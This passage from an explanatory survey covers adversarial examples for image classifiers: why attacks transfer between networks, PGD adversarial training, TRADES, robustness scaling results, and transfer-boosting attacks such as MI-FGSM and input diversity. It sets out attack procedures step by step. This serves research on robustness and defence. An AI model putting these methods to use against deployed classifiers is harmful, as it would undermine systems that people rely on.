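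Liu and colleagues also sent their images to Clarifai, a commercial image classifier whose training data, model and list of labels they did not know. Of the targeted examples made on VGG-16, 57% received labels unrelated to the true content, and 2% received labels that the researchers judged close to the target. For examples made on four networks, these figures rose to 76% and 18%. For instance, Clarifai labelled a photograph of rosehips, altered to be classified as a stupa (a Buddhist monument), as "Buddha", "gold" and "temple".

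### Stronger attacks that transferred less

Iterative attacks were much better than one-step attacks at fooling the network they were run on, but their examples seemed to transfer less well to other networks. In a 2016 ImageNet study, Kurakin and colleagues measured this on four versions of the Inception network with a budget of 16/255. The table shows the range across networks. The middle column counts only examples that turned a correct answer into an error on the surrogate, while the last column counts all examples.

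| Attack | Surrogate's error rate | Successful examples that fooled another network | Other networks' error rate on all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62–70% | 47–59% | 45–55% |
| BIM | 73–79% | 30–46% | 40–51% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 99–100% | 9–15% | 27–35% |

Kurakin and colleagues concluded that one-step attacks were best for black-box use. They suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the surrogate's weights, but did not test this.

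The evidence that iterative attacks transfer worse than FGSM was weaker for BIM than for the least-likely-class attack. BIM's error rates are only a few points below FGSM's when all examples are counted. Counting only successful examples may favour FGSM, since it succeeds on fewer images and those may be the easiest to attack on any network. Liu and colleagues found that their 100-step attack transferred about as well as a single gradient step of the same L2 size in most cases. When they kept the optimised changes very small, with a root mean square below 2, the examples transferred poorly. Strong attacks may therefore seem to transfer poorly partly because they stop just past the surrogate's decision boundary.

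The gap between single-step and iterative attacks still appears under a fixed budget. In a benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, examples made on ResNet-50 with FGSM fooled VGG-16 54.6% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the iterative version. Adding momentum, a change from 2017, raised the iterative attack's rate to 57.9%, so taking many steps does not alone prevent transfer.

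### Similar gradients or similar boundaries

Goodfellow and colleagues had argued in 2014 that nearly linear networks trained on the same task learn similar weights. If so, their gradients should point in similar directions. Papernot and colleagues found some support for this on MNIST, where the signs of the surrogate's and target's gradients agreed far more often than chance, especially for pixels in the centre of the image. But on ImageNet, Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular to each other.

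The networks' decision boundaries were much more alike. Liu and colleagues took a photograph of an anemone fish and plotted the label each network gave as they changed the image along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random one. The regions where the networks classified the image correctly had similar shapes, and the first wrong label from all three ResNets was "orange". Each network's plot contained at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels, which may be why one-step attacks rarely reach a chosen target. VGG-16 also had a small hole of wrong labels inside its correct region. The other networks had no such hole, so an attack that stopped there would fool only VGG-16.

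In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured how many different directions lead to errors. One gradient can yield many, because a perturbation need not follow it exactly. If a tenth of the gradient's full effect is enough to fool the network, up to 100 mutually perpendicular directions can achieve it. In general, if a fraction α is enough, the maximum is 1/α² or the number of pixel values, whichever is smaller.

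With an L2 budget of 5, they found an average of 44 such directions around each MNIST digit for one fully connected network, of which 25 also fooled a second network. For convolutional networks, which are more typical of image recognition, they found an average of only 15 directions, of which 2 also fooled a second convolutional network. Random combinations of the directions still fooled that second network 63% of the time. *PubDef* (2023) found some evidence of a similar low-dimensional space around three CIFAR-10 images, but it used examples made on robustly trained networks.

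The short distance between two networks' decision boundaries helps explain why larger changes transfer better. Moving along an adversarial direction on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues reached the first network's boundary after an average distance of 1.64, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. An attack that goes slightly past the first boundary is therefore likely to fool both networks. This fits Carlini and Wagner's finding that high-confidence examples transfer.

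Adversarial examples do not always transfer between models. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then changed two central pixels in every image, giving them opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. The product of the two pixels now revealed the class, but only the quadratic model could use it. Changing whether the two pixels had the same sign fooled the quadratic model. The linear model also remained easy to fool, but neither model's adversarial examples fooled the other. Two models that rely on different features of the data can therefore be vulnerable to different adversarial examples.

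### Choosing a surrogate

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a simple formula for how well an attack should transfer. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss and ĝ that of the surrogate's. With an L2 budget of ε, the attacker moves a distance ε along ĝ. If the target's loss is close to linear, it rises by

ε‖g‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. With the target's own gradient, the rise would be ε‖g‖. If ε is 0.5, ‖g‖ is 2 and cos θ is 0.3, the transfer attack raises the loss by 0.3 and the white-box attack by 1. Transfer therefore depends on how sensitive the target is and how well the gradients align.

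Demontis and colleagues added a third factor, how much the surrogate's loss varies across training sets. An attack on a highly variable surrogate may settle at a point specific to that model. This makes Kurakin and colleagues' guess about overfitting more precise. Strong regularisation reduces the variation. In tests on handwritten 8s and 9s and on Android malware, attacks on strongly regularised surrogates generally transferred better than attacks on weakly regularised ones of the same type. On the digits, this held even when the surrogates had only a fifth as much training data.

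The formula may also explain how Liu and colleagues' attacks transferred between networks whose gradients were almost perpendicular. Their changes were about 14 times larger than those Szegedy and colleagues had needed to fool AlexNet directly. If the loss were linear, changes that large would need a cosine of only about 0.07 between the gradients. But the angle is an input to the formula, so the formula does not explain why the gradients of separately trained models align at all.

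### Learning from mislabelled images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the alignment comes from the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. If the two classes are labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful for predicting the class when the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, including non-robust ones that people cannot see. If two networks learn the same non-robust features, an attack that alters those features will fool both.

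To test whether such features exist, they built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Alter the image slightly so that an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the altered image "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

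One version assigned the new class at random, so the visible content carried almost no information about the label. The other used a fixed rule that, for instance, labeled every dog as a cat. A network that learned from the visible content would classify real dogs as cats and fail the test.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
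| Altered images, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that help to classify real images. Ilyas and colleagues then trained five types of network on a fixed-rule dataset made with a ResNet-50. When the same types were trained normally, the ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled those that had learned most from this dataset. This links the patterns to transfer, although five types are a small sample.

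This explanation fits Liu and colleagues' targeted attacks less well. If an attack adds features of the target class that other networks also use, those networks should give the target label, but they did so at most 4% of the time. A perturbation computed on one network may contain too few of these shared features, and attacking four networks together may favor them.

### Replies and later tests

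Preetum Nakkiran replied by building adversarial examples that did not transfer and from which a new network could not learn to classify real images. Some adversarial examples therefore contain no useful features. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and say it supports their explanation of transfer, since the examples that lacked useful features also failed to transfer.

Gabriel Goh found that robust features could leak into the random-class training set and account for a small part of the accuracy. This objection largely does not apply to the fixed-rule set, because its robust features point to the wrong class. Goh also noted that the formal definition counts a mixture of a robust feature and useless noise as a useful non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues agree that the definition has this gap, but reply that networks trained on such mixtures would not have passed their test.

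Other critics question what "feature" means here. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) examines whether these patterns are real properties of the world or artifacts that happen to predict labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes checking whether they remain useful across different training methods.

Non-robust features also cannot fully explain transfer. Adversarial training discourages a network from using them, yet *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarially trained surrogates produced more transferable examples than ordinary networks did. The paper attributes this to a shared reliance on meaningful parts of the image, based on maps of which pixels affect each network's answer. Those maps show only a correlation, and the smoother gradients that Demontis and colleagues favoured could also contribute. The ImageNet network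 trained on one-step examples in 2017 was a worse surrogate than an ordinary one, but its gradients were masked.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) distinguishes the function a network computes from the internal values it uses to compute it. Suppose one network turns an image into a list of internal values h and outputs w · h. A second network rotates the internal values to Qh and the weights to Qw. Both networks give the same output for every image, so any altered image that fools one also fools the other. But if an attacker adds δ directly to the internal values, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by Qw · δ. If δ points along w, the second change is cos θ times the first, where θ is the angle between w and Qw. In experiments with image classifiers, attacks on the input transferred, but attacks on the internal values did not. For attacks on the input to transfer,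 networks therefore need to respond to images in similar ways, but their internal values need not match.

Which similarities between two networks matter most for transfer also depends on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that a shared underlying network mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for a version of C&W. It did not measure gradients, so the reason remains uncertain. A low transfer rate does not show that the target is robust, because the attacker may have chosen a poorly matched surrogate.

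## 2017 to 2018: projected gradient descent and training against the worst case

Training on one-step adversarial examples failed because the networks learned to defeat only the single-step attack. Mądry and colleagues instead trained against projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack that starts from random points. Their networks kept much of their accuracy even when the attacker knew the weights and took more steps than in training. Versions of this method, with much more data and computation, have since produced the most robust image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the best of these still misclassify about a quarter of test images when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, the limit used in 2017.

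### An attack inside a training problem

Mądry and colleagues expressed the goal of training as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget attack. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the weights to minimise the highest loss within the budget, averaged over the training examples. Suppose one network has a loss of 0.1 on an image and 4.0 on its worst altered version, while another has a loss of 0.3 on the image and 0.6 on its worst altered version. The first network is better under the ordinary training objective, but the second is better under the min-max objective because its worst-case loss is lower.

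If the cross-entropy loss stays below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) for every permitted change to an input, the true class always has more than half the probability, so no attack within the budget can succeed. But this guarantee requires knowing the maximum loss, and an attack finds only a lower bound on it.

Statisticians have studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's 1939 work. In 2015, Huang et al. and Shaham et al. posed versions for neural networks, but they used a single gradient step for the inner problem, as FGSM training does.

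### The PGD attack

For an L-infinity budget, PGD works as follows:

1. Choose a random perturbation δ within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ, and add α times its sign to δ.
3. Project the result back into the permitted region by clipping each entry of δ to between −ε and ε and each pixel to its valid range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. If computation allows, restart from other random points. The attack succeeds if any run fools the network.

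Projected gradient descent (PGD) increases the loss, which is the same as gradient descent on the negative loss. It uses the same update as the basic iterative method (BIM) of 2016. But BIM always starts at the original image, so running it again gives the same result, while PGD can restart from new points.

Biggio and colleagues' 2013 attack on malware detectors also used projection. But it started from the unaltered sample, lowered the classifier's score instead of raising a training loss, and scaled the gradient to length 1 instead of taking its sign.

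A small example shows why the steps and restarts matter. Take an image with two pixels, and let a and b be their changes as fractions of ε, so that both lie between −1 and 1. Suppose the loss changes by 2a + b − 4ab. The gradient is then (2 − 4b, 1 − 4a). At the original image it is (2, 1), so FGSM moves straight to (1, 1), where the loss has fallen by 1. Steps of 0.4 from the same point do much better:

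| Step | (a, b) | Gradient | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, −0.6) | 0.56 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0) | (2, −2.2) | 1.6 |
| 3 | (1, −0.4) | (3.6, −3) | 3.2 |
| 4 | (1, −0.8) | (5.2, −3) | 4.4 |
| 5 | (1, −1) | (6, −3) | 5 |

After the first step, the gradient for b changes sign, so the search changes direction. The third step would take a to 1.2, but the projection returns it to 1.

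The gradient at (−0.8, 0.9) is (−1.6, 4.2), so a run that starts there moves to (−1, 1), where the loss has risen by only 3. The gradient at (−1, 1) points out of the permitted region, so the run stays at this lower peak. With very small steps, about 38% of random starts would end there, but the chance that five independent runs would all end there is less than 1%.

### 100,000 restarts

A real network's loss could have many poor peaks of this kind. To look for them, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images and recorded the final losses. For each image, these losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, on both ordinary and PGD-trained networks. The runs reached different peaks, which were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the loss dipped between them.

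Mądry and colleagues therefore conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss will not find inputs with much higher loss than those PGD finds. If this is right, a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such "first-order" attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where a system only has to withstand attackers with limited computing power.

Restarts cannot prove the conjecture, because the permitted region around an MNIST digit has 784 dimensions and about 10²³⁶ corners, and even 100,000 runs explore very little of it. Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated maxima with higher loss may exist, but argue that first-order attacks would struggle to find them.

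The perturbation with the highest loss also does not always cause an error. Suppose one perturbation gives three classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and another gives 0.45, 0.55 and 0, where the first class is the true one. The cross-entropy is 0.92 for the first and 0.80 for the second, so an attack that maximises cross-entropy would choose the first, even though only the second fools the network. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023), Robey, Latorre and colleagues object to the min-max problem's central assumption, that the attacker's gain is exactly the trainer's loss.

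### Danskin's theorem

Once PGD has found a perturbation, the trainer has to update the weights. This is complicated because any change to the weights may also change which perturbation is worst. Under the conditions of Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967, the trainer can ignore this second effect. If the loss is smooth in the weights and a single perturbation δ* gives the maximum, then

∇θ max L(θ, x + δ, y) = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

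The trainer can therefore find the worst altered image, treat it as an ordinary training image and take the usual gradient step.

Mądry and colleagues knew that neural networks do not meet these conditions. A ReLU unit has no derivative at zero, and PGD may find only a local peak. They argued that training almost never lands exactly on that point, and that a local peak is the true maximum within some smaller region, so the update still makes progress there. But a poor peak can be useless for training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a case where the gradient is zero at a perturbation that is not the worst one, so training stops.

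A more serious problem arises even if the attack finds the exact maximum. Mądry and colleagues had concluded from the theorem that a step against the gradient at any worst-case perturbation lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that such a step can raise it.

The problem occurs when two perturbations tie for the highest loss. Suppose their gradients with respect to two weights are (2, 1) and (−2, 1). A small step of size t against the first gradient changes the weights by (−2t, −t). The first loss falls by 5t, but the second rises by 3t, so the worst-case loss also rises by 3t. Lowering only the second weight would reduce both losses. The original proof showed that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, but its conclusion that moving the other way lowers it does not follow when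 there is a tie.

Exact ties may be rare, but with steps of ordinary size a near-tie can cause the same problem, and the 100,000 restarts reached many separate peaks of nearly equal height. Latorre and colleagues propose combining the gradients from several adversarial examples into one direction that lowers the worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training with this method than with PGD. However, PGD still does better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a standard way of rescaling values inside a network. Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain why.

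In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) also proved that alternating between attack and training may never converge, even for a linear classifier, although a robust solution exists. In the 2017 experiments, however, the loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training, so the experiments support the method more than the theorem does.

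### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network on 40-step PGD examples with ε = 0.3, and a CIFAR-10 network on 7-step examples with ε = 8/255. They didn't restart the attack during training, since each image got a new random start each time it was used. The table gives each network's accuracy. In the last row, the attacker computed the examples on a separately trained copy of the network.

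| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| PGD, transferred from a copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The strongest PGD attack used 20 runs of 100 steps on MNIST and one run of 20 steps on CIFAR-10. The same CIFAR-10 network had 3.5% accuracy under this attack after ordinary training and 0.0% after training on FGSM examples, although the FGSM-trained version classified 95.1% of FGSM examples correctly.

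These results partly support the conjecture about first-order attacks. Carlini and Wagner's loss did no better than cross-entropy, but on MNIST extra steps and restarts lowered accuracy by almost four points. Later tests on CIFAR-10 suggest that a good PGD attack misses few adversarial examples on networks trained this way. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that AutoAttack usually lowers accuracy only about 1% further than 40 steps of PGD. The conjecture does not extend to every network. On a defensively distilled one, most cross-entropy gradients round to zero, so PGD would usually have no gradient to follow.

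The high MNIST score is partly due to the dataset. Mądry and colleagues inspected the trained network and found that it used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer. Each of these three compared single pixels with a threshold and output zero for anything darker. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so a threshold between the two removes changes of up to 0.3. This doesn't work for colour photographs, and even on MNIST, thresholds alone were not enough. When the researchers built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

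### Larger networks

A network may be large enough to separate the training images but too small to separate the regions of permitted changes around them. For example, a straight line can divide two sets of points and still cut through the boxes of permitted changes around some of them. In that case, a robust boundary has to bend around the boxes.

Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST by starting with a very small network and repeatedly doubling its size. Small networks that could learn the digits with ordinary training learned nothing from PGD examples and gave every image the same label. Larger networks reached a lower worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times as wide mainly improved accuracy on unaltered images, which rose from 79.4% to 87.3%, while accuracy under 20-step PGD rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

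### The loss of ordinary accuracy

Even the wide network classified fewer unaltered images correctly than its ordinarily trained version, at 87.3% compared with 95.2%. TRADES, a method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, makes this trade-off adjustable. It divides the errors under attack into two groups. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result, the network misclassified 12.7% of images before any attack. Another 41.5% were correct but close enough to a boundary for PGD to push them across. TRADES gives each group its own term:

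minimise L(θ, x, y) + β · max D(F(x), F(x + δ)),

where F gives the network's probabilities and D measures how much they change under the worst permitted perturbation. A larger β puts more weight on keeping the answer stable and less on getting the original image right.

The best β depends on the network. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues used several values of β to train a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of small patches, on CIFAR-10. As β rose from 2 to 6, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with β at 3 and fell to 70.69% at 6.

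*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the gap in accuracy on unaltered images between robust and ordinarily trained networks, using 186 robust networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the 41 robust networks with an exact counterpart trained ordinarily were on average 7.9 points less accurate. On ImageNet at 4/255, the average gap was 8.5 points. The accuracies of the ordinarily trained networks came from other published work, so other differences in training may explain part of the gap.

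### More training images

PGD training on a small dataset eventually leads to robust overfitting, where robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but starts to fall on new ones. Robey and colleagues cite this as another failure of the min-max approach. As with catastrophic overfitting, a common precaution is to keep the version of the network that does best against PGD on held-out images.

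More training images help much more. In one test, Wu and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 images with images from a diffusion model, which generates new pictures resembling its training data. With only the original images, their transformer correctly classified 77.16% of unaltered test images and 56.85% of PGD examples. When 90% of the training images were generated, these figures rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. Since both rose, part of the apparent trade-off between them comes from a lack of data. Transformers need unusually large amounts of data, so other networks may gain less.

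Bartoldson and colleagues looked for the best balance between network size and data. They fitted this formula to hundreds of CIFAR-10 training runs:

loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E.

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The other letters are fitted constants, and α and β here are unrelated to PGD's step size or TRADES. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. The formula also adjusts B and E for the quality of the generated images, which previous scaling formulas did not.

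According to the fit, network size and the amount of training data should grow at about the same rate, and the network that set the 2023 record was too large for its training data. It had 267 million weights and a robust accuracy of 70.69%. With the same training computation, a network of 79 million weights trained on more images reached 71.59%. A larger network trained on 500 million images reached 73.71%.

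Each training update with 10-step PGD takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary update, and the largest run needed more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations for images of 32 by 32 pixels.

Higher scores since then have come from longer training and from changes made after training. Wu and colleagues reached 74.97% with a large transformer, and 95.76% on unaltered images. They credit the transformer design, but they trained it for 10,000 epochs, compared with 2,000 for the network it was meant to beat. After 2,000 epochs it scored 72.17%, only about one point above that network. In July 2026, Bunzel listed 75.28% as RobustBench's best CIFAR-10 result at 8/255. It came from MeanSparse, a 2024 method that removes small variations from the internal features of a trained network. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the best result was 44.78%.

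### A ceiling near 90%

According to a formula fitted by Bartoldson and colleagues, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. Getting close to that limit would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024. These figures are extrapolated far beyond any network the team trained, and a better training method could change them.

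They also tested whether people could do better. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it got wrong without an attack. Three members of the team and OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled the altered versions. An image counted as valid if two of the four gave the correct label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed their original class. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

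This adds to the evidence from MNIST that a permitted change can alter the correct label, here at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The attacks targeted a robust network, and changes that fool such a network often also alter what people see.

If people can correctly label every image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole set is 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. This match is suggestive at best, since only three people took part, all researchers on the project. They also mislabeled some of the unaltered images. Without the 727 unclear images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%, which still leaves the network about 17 percentage points behind.

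### ImageNet

Robust training on ImageNet started later because its images are much larger. In 2022, *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* reported 47.60% robust accuracy. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, improved robustness by using convolutions in a network's first layers instead of cutting the image directly into patches. Their best network reached 59.4% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255.

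In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models on up to a billion images from the web. To save computation, they did most of the training on shrunken images with a one-step attack, then finished briefly with three-step PGD on full-size images. In a test on ImageNet alone, using three steps from the start doubled the computation but gave the same robust accuracy of 52.5%.

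The table shows how the results changed with network size and data. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are vision transformers of increasing size. Robust accuracy is accuracy against 20 steps of PGD at 4/255.

| Network | Images added to ImageNet | Computation (10¹⁹ operations) | Accuracy, unaltered | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 0.5 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | None | 1.7 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
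| ViT-H | None | 5.7 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | 13 million | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-H | 13 million | 8.1 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | 400 million | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | 1.3 billion | 38.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Without extra images, moving from ViT-L to ViT-H took more than three times the computation and added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy. Adding 13 million images to ViT-L's training set raised its robust accuracy by 1.4 points with no extra computation. Network size is important, as Mądry and colleagues had found, but only with enough training data.

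The largest network, with a billion weights, reached 71.0% under AutoAttack and 83.9% on unaltered images. Bunzel gives RobustBench's best ImageNet result in July 2026 as 62.12%, but his list does not include the networks trained by Wang and colleagues. Almost all the ImageNet networks on that list used no extra training images. The ImageNet figures are not directly comparable with those for CIFAR-10, because the usual perturbation budget for ImageNet is half as large.

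### Attacks measured in other norms

PGD training protects a network only against the changes permitted during training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes the method's robustness as good at least for the norm used in training. In the 2017 tests, the MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply once ε slightly exceeded the training value of 0.3.

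That network seemed to resist L2 changes well, even at a budget of 4.5. But Mądry and colleagues tested this only with PGD, and the network's thresholds may have weakened the attack. For any pixel well below a threshold, the filter's output and gradient are both zero, so the gradient gives PGD no indication that a large change would cross the threshold. An L2 attacker could make such a change to a few pixels, although an L-infinity attacker limited to 0.3 could not.

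On ImageNet, an L2 budget of 2 is too small to change every value by the L-infinity limit of 4/255, which would take an L2 norm of about 6.1. But it allows larger changes to fewer values, such as altering 400 of the 150,528 values by 0.1 each, about six times that limit. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, Swin-B, trained only against L-infinity changes, scored 56.2% against L-infinity attacks, 47.9% against L2 attacks and 23.9% against L1 attacks with a budget of 75.

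Training on more data narrowed the gap for L2. The billion-weight network scored 70.4% under L2 attack, almost the same as its 71.0% under L-infinity attack, without having trained on any L2 examples. Under L1 attack it scored 46.7%, about twice Swin-B's score but far below its own score in the norm it was trained on.

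## From 2017: making attacks transfer to unseen models

The basic iterative method (BIM) fools its surrogate almost every time, but its examples often fail on other networks. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, treated this as overfitting. They compared making an adversarial example to training a network, with the surrogate as the training data and the unseen target as the test data. By this analogy, techniques that help a network generalise to new images, such as momentum or more varied data, should also help an attack transfer to new networks. Most later transfer attacks have also borrowed techniques from training. The best of them fool undefended networks of very different designs, but few have much effect on an adversarially trained target.

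### Momentum

When Dong and colleagues increased BIM's steps from 1 to 10, it fooled the surrogate more often and other networks less often. Their remedy, the momentum iterative method (MI-FGSM), keeps a running total of past gradients, g, and follows the sign of that total instead of the sign of the latest gradient:

gₖ₊₁ = μgₖ + ∇L(θ, xₖ, y) / ‖∇L(θ, xₖ, y)‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁)).

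Gradients can differ greatly in size from one step to the next, so the attack divides each one by its L1 norm before adding it to the running sum. The decay factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. With μ at 0, they keep none and the attack is the same as BIM. Transfer was best with μ at about 1, the value at which earlier gradients keep their full weight.

Suppose an image has two pixels, and the gradient for the second pixel changes sign at step 2:

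| Step | Gradient | Divided by L1 norm | Running total g | BIM's moves | MI-FGSM's moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) | up, up | up, up |
| 2 | (0.7, −0.3) | (0.7, −0.3) | (1.3, 0.1) | up, down | up, up |
| 3 | (6, 4) | (0.6, 0.4) | (1.9, 0.5) | up, up | up, up |

With steps of 5 on the 0 to 255 scale, BIM changes the two pixels by 15 and 5, while MI-FGSM changes both by 15. The example uses the same gradients for both attacks, although in practice the gradients would differ after step 2.

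Dong and colleagues suggest that a surrogate's loss has isolated peaks that other networks lack, like the small region of wrong labels that Liu and colleagues had found in VGG-16, and that momentum could carry the search past these peaks. Successive steps did point in more similar directions with MI-FGSM than with BIM. But this also makes the total perturbation larger in the L2 norm (21.2 instead of 15.8 in the example), which the researchers acknowledge may also help the attack transfer.

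The table gives success rates on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. All attacks used Inception v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, and the iterative attacks ran for ten steps. The last two columns are for networks defended with ensemble adversarial training.

| Attack | Surrogate | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Defended Inception v3 | Defended Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 11.3% | 4.8% |
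| BIM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 7.5% | 4.1% |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 15.1% | 7.8% |

Momentum roughly doubled BIM's success on every unseen network, but the rates for the defended networks stayed low.

### Training on other networks' examples

Ensemble adversarial training trains a network partly on adversarial examples made using other, fixed networks, so it should protect against transfer attacks in particular. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a network robust to these examples has a bounded error rate under a new transfer attack, if that attack is not much stronger, on average, than the ones used in training.

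Dong and colleagues attacked six networks at once by averaging their logits, then tested the resulting images on a seventh. With 20 steps, MI-FGSM fooled two defended versions of Inception v3 37.6% and 40.3% of the time and the defended Inception-ResNet v2 23.3% of the time, more than twice BIM's rates. The six attacked networks always included the other two defended ones, which probably helped.

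Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested a similar defence on five faked-face detectors. Without it, examples made on one detector fooled a different detector 68.7% of the time, averaged over three attacks at a budget of 9/255. Training each detector on PGD examples made on its own architecture cut the rate to 34.2%, and training on PGD examples from several architectures cut it to 14.4%. However, the test attacks used the same five architectures as surrogates. When the test images also came from a different dataset, attacks succeeded 54.1% of the time against the multi-architecture defence, barely less than the 55.8% without adversarial training.

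### The NIPS 2017 competition

Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, describe a contest in which independent teams wrote the attacks and the defences. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. The attack programs could not query the defences and had 500 seconds to alter each batch of 100 images, within a perturbation limit that varied from 4/255 to 16/255. The organisers collected 5,000 new images for the final round so that nobody could tune a program to them.

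The defended Inception-ResNet v2 won the first round. Tramèr and colleagues then released its weights, and most of the leading defences in the final round built on it. Attackers could use the same network as a surrogate, so the targets were more familiar than one would expect from the rules.

A Tsinghua University team that included Dong won all three tracks. Its untargeted attack ran MI-FGSM on eight networks together, including the defended Inception-ResNet v2, and scored 78.2%, compared with 34.6% for FGSM. Its defence used a separate denoising network to subtract the perturbation before classification. The team trained this denoiser to make the classifier's later layers respond to the cleaned image as they did to the original, rather than to match the original pixels. With this defence, the classifier got 95.3% of attacked images right on average.

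Defences with high averages still failed badly against some attacks. The winning defence was 11.8% accurate against the attack that worked best on it. The defended Inception-ResNet v2, which the organisers supplied as a baseline, averaged 77.3% but fell to 1.9% in its worst case. The entry ranked 24th had the highest worst-case accuracy, at 53.6%. Attacks were uneven too, as each met at least one defence that it fooled no more than about 34% of the time.

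### Random resizing and padding

Randomly altering training images is a standard way to reduce overfitting, and *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applied the same idea to attacks. At each step, with probability p, its method (DI-FGSM) enlarges a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width of up to 329 pixels, then randomly pads it with zeros to a width of 330 pixels. The method computes the gradient through this transformation and uses that gradient to update the original image.

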